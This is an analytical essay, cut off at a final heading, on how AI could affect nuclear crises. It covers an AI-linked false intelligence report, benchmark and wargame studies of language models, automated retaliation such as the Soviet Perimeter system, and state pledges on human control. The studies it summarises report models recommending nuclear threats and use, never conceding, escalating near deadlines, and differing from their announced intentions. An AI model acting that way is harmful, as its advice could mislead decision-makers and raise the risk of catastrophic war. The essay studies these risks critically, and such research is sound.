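In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a news agency's summary of the CNN story. The military called off the operation after officials found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo.

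The public account depends on four anonymous sources. One said the report was "entirely false" but judged that it "almost started a war". US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment. CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going.

In this incident, an error from an ordinary chatbot apparently passed through an analyst into a report that other people acted on. It did not involve ICBMs or a warning of missile launch, but Shanahan had warned a year earlier that language models used outside nuclear command could affect nuclear planning in this way. He thought they might be a more immediate risk than AI inside nuclear command.

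People make such mistakes without AI too. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection found none. A single incident also can't show whether chatbots make false reports more common, since nobody outside the military knows how many reports analysts write with chatbots or how many of those are wrong.

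Officials found the error before anyone boarded the ship. A ship takes days to cross an ocean, so there is usually time to question a report about its cargo. A president's staff would have only minutes to find a similar mistake in a summary of missile data.

### What models recommend when asked once

Early studies of language models in military crises tested models that developers have long since replaced, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented countries and found that most models escalated, in rare cases to the point of nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

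In the largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight American and Chinese models 151 nuclear policy scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. In 76 of them, which concerned escalation in a crisis, the model had to recommend one of five actions to a named nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every model every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

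Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. There is no correct rate to compare these figures with, because a nuclear threat might sometimes deter an attack. Jensen and colleagues also did not have human experts answer the same questions, so the benchmark does not show whether the models are more or less cautious than people.

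The models often changed their answers when the researchers simply asked again.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Nuclear option in some answers but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% of questions | 13% of questions |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
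| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

Five identical answers is a demanding standard, because a model that gave its usual answer 84 or 85 times in 100 would meet it only about 43 per cent of the time. At least four of the five answers matched on 67 per cent of the escalation questions. The researchers also used a setting that adds some randomness to the model's wording. A less random setting would probably make the answers more uniform, but not necessarily better.

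The disagreement between nuclear and non-nuclear options is harder to excuse. If two officers asked DeepSeek the same question, it could advise one to threaten nuclear force and the other to avoid it. Staff could find such cases by asking the question several times and comparing the answers. But consistency isn't a sign of restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model, and it recommended both nuclear use and no escalation more often than any other.

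Wording had a smaller effect. In some versions of each scenario, the researchers added one sentence saying the state's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly. All the questions were in English, but Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

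The state the model was advising mattered more. Averaged across the models, the nuclear share was about 31 per cent when the adviser worked for North Korea and 10 per cent when it worked for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. This isn't necessarily bias, because some states threaten early nuclear use as a matter of policy, and in a sample of longer answers the models often cited states' nuclear policies, including China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the difference could mislead American staff who ask a model to play the opponent. They might expect a nuclear threat partly because of the country's name, even if the facts of the crisis didn't suggest one.

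Caution in a crisis also didn't carry over to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Some of those refusals may come from the format, which only let models cooperate or not cooperate. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions.

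### What models do in a simulated war

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave when a crisis continues and an opponent responds. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games averaging about 16 turns.

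Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender through conventional attacks and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
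|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | never | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | once | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | twice | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be slightly too high, because it counts any action at or above a certain level of escalation, and some of the higher levels are only threats. A model that threatened a strategic strike without using tactical weapons would still count as having used them. Even so, the models' written reasoning often treated limited nuclear use as an ordinary way to apply pressure.

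No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their escalation after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a fixed final turn. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and several did so again just before it escalated. A short safety test without a deadline could have given testers the same false confidence. However, Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. A final turn also differs from a president's shortage of time, because the model could reason at length each turn but would lose if it was behind at the end.

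The rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear attacks destroyed military forces, but the conditions for victory didn't include civilian deaths. In some scenarios, a leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again. A player who wants to win under these rules has little reason to concede, so the lack of concessions may be due more to the game than to the models. People playing the same game might also escalate, but Payne did not test human players.

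Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from a rule about accidents. Once a side acted at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing its choice with a more extreme one. GPT had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. A critique on LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only make matters worse. Real accidents can also interrupt an attack, for example when a weapon fails or an order doesn't arrive. The three wars are therefore poor evidence of how often models would choose all-out war.

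Models seem to choose nuclear use more readily in the game than in the benchmark, but part of the difference arises because each game involves many decisions. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of its decisions, and each decision was independent, it would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its benchmark answers but reached it in 64 per cent of Payne's games. Repeated decisions can't explain the whole gap. Since the model was the same, much of the rest probably comes from the game's rules, its deadlines and an opponent that keeps escalating.

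### Would a supervised adviser behave this way?

There is good reason to doubt that these results apply to nuclear command. Payne had the models act as leaders running a war, whereas armed forces say they want software that assists staff. Such software would normally offer several options with reasons, and officers could question, correct or ignore it. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tests. Jensen and colleagues accept that single multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

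The objection is a good reason not to use the simulations to estimate the probability of nuclear war. It is weaker against the finding that a model's advice can change with a deadline, a country's name or a second request, because those changes came from the models and the questions. A supervising officer who sees only one answer would not notice them. The officer would have to ask the question in several ways, which takes time, or know from earlier tests where the model is unreliable.

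Supervision would also catch some errors. If the software wrongly recommended a nuclear strike in 2 per cent of crises, and officials followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did (8.3 per cent of the time), they would accept a wrong recommendation to strike in about one crisis in 600. This assumes that officials are equally likely to reject every error, but they would probably find a wrong recommendation more convincing if it matched what they already feared, and a crisis that misled the software could mislead them in the same way.

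A recommendation to strike is the easiest kind of error to notice. The software would more often affect a decision by summarising reports, leaving out an option or describing a movement of launchers as threatening. The false report about the Chinese ship made a factual claim and, as far as is publicly known, did not advise boarding it. People decided for themselves what to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon and that the danger lies with people. That is compatible with Slovic and Lin's concern, because in their account people still make the decision, but AI shapes what they know.

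A better experiment would give officers in a simulated crisis no AI advice, sound advice or advice with a planted error, such as a false claim that an opponent had armed its missiles. Researchers could then measure how often the officers found the error, whether they chose a nuclear option and how long they took to decide. Measuring time matters because the aircraft experiments and model simulations compare choices, so they do not show whether advice makes people act sooner. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models work together, and for experts to answer the benchmark's questions so that their answers can be compared with the models'. Armed forces could do both in exercises they already hold.

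## Why might nuclear use become harder to predict?

AI could make nuclear use harder to predict for the government that adopts it, for its opponents and for outside analysts. A language model that changes its advice when an officer asks the same question twice is hard for its own users to predict. An opponent may not know which of its actions would trigger a nuclear launch, and analysts may be unable to estimate how likely nuclear war is. Reducing one kind of uncertainty can increase another. For example, if a government announced that its missiles would launch automatically under certain conditions, an opponent would know exactly what to avoid, but the government could no longer be sure what its own forces would do after a false alarm.

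Some of this uncertainty is deliberate. American policy leaves open when a president would order a nuclear strike, and Podvig suggests that Russia may have written launch on warning into its policy partly to complicate an attacker's planning. The question is how much AI would add to the uncertainty that governments already create on purpose.

### What leaders cannot know about their own systems

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig writes that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain its assessment is correct. The problem is worst when software has to judge an opponent's intentions, a task that SIPRI considers harder than predicting where a missile will land.

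The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts that officials gave it mainly data that fitted their belief that America was aggressive. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN's users chose its data themselves and still didn't recognise their own assumptions in its output. Users of a modern system would find such assumptions harder to recognise, because its developers may have trained it on more material than anyone could read.

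An update can also change how the software behaves. A president who has learned from exercises that the software tends to overestimate threats might discount its warnings in a crisis, unaware that engineers have since corrected the fault.

### How an attack on a satellite could look like the start of a nuclear war

Entanglement makes an opponent's reaction hard to predict because one satellite can serve both a regional war and nuclear warning. An imaginary war over Taiwan shows how this could lead to escalation:

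1. China fires conventional ballistic missiles at American air bases in the Pacific.
2. American infrared satellites detect the launches. Their data warn the bases and help missile-defence crews find their targets.
3. China blinds some of the satellites so that more of its missiles get through.
4. The same satellites watch for ICBMs, so the United States has also lost part of its warning of a nuclear attack.
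5. American officials don't know why China did this. As Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, points out, a nuclear first strike could also begin with attacks on warning and communications satellites.
6. The United States readies its bombers as a precaution. Chinese leaders believe they have carried out a conventional operation, so they see nuclear preparations that they can't explain.

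How alarmed the American officials should be depends on how often China would blind the satellites in a conventional war. Suppose they put the chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike at 1 per cent, and think it would blind the satellites in 90 per cent of such cases. If it would also do so in 30 per cent of conventional wars, the attack should raise their estimate to only about 3 per cent. If it would do so in just 1 per cent of conventional wars, their estimate should rise to 48 per cent. The 3 per cent estimate is more reasonable, because the satellites are obvious targets in a conventional war. But frightened officials may not reason this way, and they would have less satellite data to compare with radar data when judging any later alarm.

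Like warning satellites, GPS satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. They guide conventional bombs and carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Shabbir describes a wider move towards "hybrid" nuclear command systems, which rely partly on civilian and commercial satellites. These give commanders spare routes for their data, but an opponent may not know which commercial satellites matter to nuclear forces. Ayala Arboleda concludes in *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector* that private companies' involvement is neither inherently stabilising nor destabilising. That seems right, because the loss of one satellite is less alarming when many others can do the same job.

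AI could make attacks on space systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces more tempting. SIPRI is concerned that a state might use AI for a sophisticated cyberattack on such a system, and that the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Software that combines conventional and nuclear warning data would also be a shared target. An intruder who was only copying data could look much like one preparing to disable the system.

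Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames in which military officers, government officials and academics played leaders in a tense crisis. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The games did not test AI, but they suggest that leaders wouldn't necessarily treat nuclear command systems as off limits.

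The war in Ukraine, however, shows that an attack on nuclear-related equipment doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and a strategic early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its policy since November 2024 allows their use after attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see the strikes as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. It might judge the same strikes by the United States very differently.

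### Missiles that could carry either kind of warhead

Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. SIPRI cites Russia's short-range Iskander as an example. China's DF-26, which can reach Guam, is another with a longer range. In November 2024 Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile was not carrying a nuclear warhead, and Russia had notified the United States shortly before the launch.

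Better classifiers can't remove this ambiguity. A satellite detects only the exhaust plume, so software might identify a DF-26 with 99 per cent confidence and still be unable to determine whether its warhead was nuclear. Intelligence from before the launch would be more useful. According to Podvig, a separate directorate of the Russian defence ministry, the 12th, looks after nuclear warheads and has traditionally delivered them from storage to the forces. AI that compared satellite images of storage sites might detect such a delivery. Detecting none would be weaker evidence, because the warheads could have been moved under cloud cover or before the crisis.

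A government can wait for a single missile to land, since one warhead can't destroy a large nuclear force, but waiting is harder when 50 are coming. Software that estimated the damage would need an assumption about whether the warheads were nuclear or conventional, and that assumption could determine whether the president saw a regional battle or a nuclear attack. The opponent would not know which assumption the programmers had chosen.

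### Secret settings and systems that react to each other

Alarm thresholds are also hidden from opponents. Suppose a state's software alerts commanders when it estimates at least a 95 per cent chance that an opponent is preparing to attack. The opponent's annual exercise usually scores about 85 per cent, so it doesn't trigger an alert. During a crisis, the state secretly lowers the threshold to 80 per cent. The opponent holds its usual exercise and triggers an alert for the first time.

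The state might have good reason to lower the threshold, since an attack is more likely in a crisis. But an opponent can't see that change in a computer the way it can photograph bombers leaving their bases. Military procedures already have hidden settings, such as the number of actions an operator must take to release a regional warning. Software adds many more, and contractors can change some of them in a routine update.

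Two warning systems could also react to each other. In a hypothetical example, a false signal leads country A's software to recommend a 10-point increase in readiness, and A's commanders follow it. B's software detects the increase and recommends a proportional one, A's software responds in turn, and so on. If A raises its readiness by *a* points for every point of increase it sees in B, and B by *b* points for every point it sees in A, A's total increase is 10 ÷ (1 − *ab*) points, as long as *ab* is less than 1.

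| A's response to each point | B's response to each point | A's total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 points |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 40 points |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 100 points |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | keeps growing |

The last small change in B's software turns a large but limited reaction into one that grows until somebody stops it. A's engineers could not find this danger by testing their own system, because it depends on a number that B keeps secret.

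Cold War plans had a similar structure without AI. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, describe Soviet plans to strike first if Moscow saw NATO preparing to use nuclear weapons. The American war plan also had an option to strike first on clear warning of an impending attack. Each side could therefore have treated the other's precautions as a reason to fire. Burr and Savranskaya add that pre-emption was never official Soviet doctrine and that Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

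Automated systems can go through such a cycle much faster than people. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before prices recovered. The trading programs could trade without human approval. There is no public evidence that nuclear forces change their readiness this way, and an officer who has to approve each step can break the cycle. The comparison will become more relevant if commanders start approving such recommendations routinely.

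### Provocation by a third party

Someone outside the dispute could also start the reaction. During the Cold War, strategists worried about "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party deliberately provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. No such war happened, but Johnson (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that AI makes one more plausible because it lowers the cost and skill needed to deceive governments. A third party might interfere with warning systems or spread false information during a crisis. Johnson expects leaders who face too much information and unfamiliar technology to rely more on quick, intuitive judgements.

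Johnson's main example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The minister had believed a crude fabrication that needed no AI, but the only known response was a tweet, and Israel could correct the story easily.

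Faking a missile attack would be much harder than faking a news report, because officers would compare the satellite data with radar. Johnson accepts that an attack on warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups for now. The more realistic danger is that a third party misleads leaders about an opponent's intentions, which officers cannot check with radar. An anonymous cyberattack on an American warning satellite during a crisis with China might mislead American officials in this way, since they would probably suspect China first.

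### Why analysts cannot put a number on the risk

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This record is reassuring but statistically weak, because it can't rule out a 3.6 per cent chance of nuclear use every year, which would mean nuclear use about once every 28 years on average. Even with a risk that high, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without any.

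New software makes the old record less relevant. If warning and planning systems changed so much that analysts had to restart their count of years without nuclear use, five such years would rule out only an annual risk above 45 per cent by the same standard. Engineers would probably have updated the software several times by then.

Near misses provide more data, but governments hide many of them. Podvig calls the Soviet record "fragmentary and incomplete", although he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. He reports that Soviet engineers designed their command system so that an unauthorised launch would be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, a rate too low for any test to confirm.

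Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 specialists in which a large majority thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The survey is useful evidence of professional opinion, but the specialists have no record of AI-assisted nuclear crises to draw on, so neither critics nor supporters can measure how much AI raises or lowers the risk.

### The case for automatic retaliation

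Some strategists think more automation could make nuclear use easier to predict. A threat to retaliate can seem hollow if carrying it out would be suicidal, because the opponent may expect the leader to back down. A machine that launches automatically when an opponent crosses a stated line removes the leader's option to back down. This makes it a commitment device, a way of binding oneself in advance so that others believe a threat. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

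Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States may need such a system for its defence. New weapons such as stealthy cruise missiles could kill American leaders before they gave an order, and automatic retaliation would make such an attack pointless. An opponent that knew the exact rule for retaliation would also have less reason to guess at American intentions.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that an aggressor could use the same logic. In their experiments, British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Russia first vaguely warned NATO against missile or air strikes on the invading troops, then explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO went ahead. In one version of the threat, an AI system would launch the weapon automatically.

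In a survey of 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with the other explicit threat. The share strongly opposed to crossing Russia's line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

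Schwartz and Horowitz then tested 117 members of Parliament, who read both versions of the explicit threat.

| MPs' average answer | Vague warning | Explicit threat | Explicit threat with automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

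Automation made the MPs slightly more willing to back down, a statistically significant difference. It had no significant effect on whether they believed the threat or expected an accident. The 2026 article's summary that automated threats were more credible therefore fits the public much better than the politicians who might face such threats.

One explanation Schwartz and Horowitz suggest for the MPs' answers is that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. If so, the automated threat worked partly because it was harder to predict, which weakens the argument that automation makes nuclear use more predictable.

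The experiment also removed the main practical difficulty of proving that the system is switched on, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. In a real crisis, a leader could announce automatic retaliation while secretly keeping a way to cancel it. A government cannot show that it has given up control of a computer as convincingly as a driver in a game of chicken can by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubts could make the threat less effective, and they do not recommend building these systems.

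### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. The best evidence supports only part of the popular account of its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand. In that account, a computer constantly watches for an attack and can destroy the United States without human help.

The best-documented part is a set of command missiles, which could radio launch orders to other missiles while flying overhead. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a test on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The missile relayed the order from space to an ICBM in Kazakhstan, which launched towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both missiles but did not recognise the test's purpose. According to Podvig, command missiles could reach individual silos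 directly, so the order would get through even if an attack had destroyed every headquarters in between.

Perimeter could not start a war in peacetime. The leadership first had to send a preliminary command that made a launch order possible. A reserve command post could then issue the order, but only after confirming nuclear explosions and losing contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes a similar list of conditions from David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system. In Hoffman's account, duty officers in an underground bunker would launch the command missiles.

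Witnesses disagree about whether the system could also work without those officers. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command missiles and that nobody needed to push a button. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Viktor Surikov, who said he had designed the sensor trigger, told Hines in 1993 that it "was never realized". Surikov said the head of the General Staff rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

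Other evidence mostly supports Surikov. General Andrian Danilevich also said the Soviet Union had stopped work on automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. However, Burr and Savranskaya note that several interviewees believed the trigger was in place for use in a crisis. Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders had considered full automation but kept people in the bunker as a "human firewall". Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that the command system never operated in the fully automatic mode. It is unclear how much freedom the bunker officers would have had. Blair wrote that a small team would only carry out mechanical procedures, leaving little room for judgement.

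Perimeter's current condition is even less clear. Warrior Maven reports that a Russian named Yesin claimed it still works and has been "improved", but could not establish what this meant. None of these accounts describes AI in the system.

The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it couldn't have worked as a commitment device against the United States. Hoffman considers the secrecy a dangerous mistake. Podvig found that officials in the 1980s discussed telling the adversary whenever they activated an automatic mode, but the idea didn't get enough support. We can therefore learn little from Perimeter about whether public automatic threats deter anyone.

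Perimeter may have calmed Soviet leaders. Thompson (2009) reports that they could respond to an ambiguous alarm by switching the system on and waiting. They could switch it off if the alarm was false, and if the alarm was real, retaliation would follow even if they were dead. A former Soviet official quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads".

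This is the strongest argument for some automation, because it bases the decision on actual explosions instead of a warning, and explosions are much easier to confirm. The argument holds only if leaders trust the system. Podvig thinks the Soviet leadership felt able to wait. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 American targets. Surikov, however, said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders doubted their forces could absorb an attack and respond, and preferred to strike first.

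### Would certain retaliation make accidents worse?

An automatic system launches whenever its sensors wrongly report that the trigger has occurred. Suppose the sensors make this error once in every ten years of crisis, and officers would recognise 95 per cent of the errors. A mistaken launch would then happen about once in 200 years of crisis with officers in charge, compared with once in ten years without them.

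The choice of trigger matters as much as the officers do. The imaginary Russian system in the British experiments would fire when it detected a missile launch or strike aircraft, which sensors can easily get wrong. Perimeter's conditions were much stricter, and sunlight on clouds could not have met them. RAND nevertheless lists a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three ways an unintended nuclear war might begin. Asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin said it was only switched on in a crisis, but an earthquake can also happen during a crisis. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but clearly higher in a crisis.

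Strict conditions also give less protection if one event can meet several of them. In a conventional war, attacks on shared satellites and communications might already have cut off the leadership. A single nuclear explosion, whether accidental or set off by a third party, could then meet the remaining conditions. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after a single explosion, presumably because they would have considered it an accident, but Blair describes Perimeter's response as a massive salvo.

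The United States has faced part of this problem even with people deciding whether to launch. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. An opponent could not have known exactly what those commanders would do. But a commander could have waited for another report or decided that one explosion did not mean war, whereas an automatic system could do either only if its designers had foreseen that case.

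## What rules and changes of posture would reduce the danger?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. These promises would forbid a machine from launching missiles on its own authority, but few clearly cover software that sorts warnings, ranks targets or drafts advice. No government can check whether another is keeping its promise. Changes to missiles, satellites and launch plans would do more to relieve the pressure on leaders. Some of these changes would barely weaken deterrence, while others would mean accepting the loss of hundreds of missiles in an attack.

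### What states have promised

Most of the wording in the table comes from the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The last column is an interpretation.

| State | Operative words | Stages the words reach |
|---|---|---|
| United States | a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | warning, advice, decision and launch order |
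| Britain and France | human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions (2022) | warning, advice, decision and launch order |
| China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | decision |
| Russia | human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | unclear |
| India | decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | decision |
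| Pakistan | supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons | decision |
| Israel and North Korea | no statement in the fact sheet | none |

Pakistan also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the "Blueprint for Action", which came out of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea and contains the broader phrase about "informing and executing" decisions. In June 2025, SIPRI wrote that just over half of the nuclear-armed states had made an explicit promise. Russia and India have since made clearer statements.

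In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes this promise as a first among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, although Britain had promised "human political control" of its weapons four months earlier. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the American promise but left out "all actions". The change may mean nothing, but read strictly, the older text requires a person at every critical step between the sensor and the president, while a single officer somewhere along the way could satisfy the newer one.

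The November 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi is narrower, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses it as "low-hanging fruit", arguing that leaders were never likely to give that decision to a machine. That is probably true, but the understanding still has some value because it is the only one between the two governments on this subject, and later talks could start from it. China went a little further in a November 2025 white paper that calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", though that phrase may not cover warning satellites or intelligence programs.

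Russia's position makes a stricter agreement hard to write. In December 2024 it called human control of weapons with AI "an important constraint", but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "reliability" and "explainability" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. The lack of definitions is a fair objection, but a rule about warning software would need some of those terms, and refusing to use them until they are defined also delays agreement on what they mean.

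Governments have weakened such language before. According to Shanahan, the first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI contained the phrase about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The joint paper that Britain, France and the United States submitted in 2022 contains the nuclear promise but doesn't mention AI.

### American law and the United Nations votes

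Congress put a version of the promise into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the yearly defence policy law. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI "should not" weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of" a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. This wording sets a policy but doesn't forbid any particular system. The word "execution" also limits this clause to what happens after the president has decided, so it would cover a program that sent a launch order by itself, but not one that gave the president a false picture of an attack.

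Congress returned to the subject in 2026. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported that summer (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In June the House Armed Services Committee passed its own version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act after debating around 900 amendments, several of them on nuclear issues (Salem, *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi’s and others*, 2026). In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to add "robust guardrails". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in early December.

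The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. That includes warning and communications as well as the decision to fire. The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

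The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Such resolutions aren't binding, and every nuclear weapon state abstained or voted against this one (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). The United States voted no, even though its own policy already promises much of what the Assembly demanded.

The United States seems to object to international rules as such. A wider resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation said the resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The resolution set up only a series of informal discussions, the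 first of which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

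### Would the promises stop a bad warning or bad advice?

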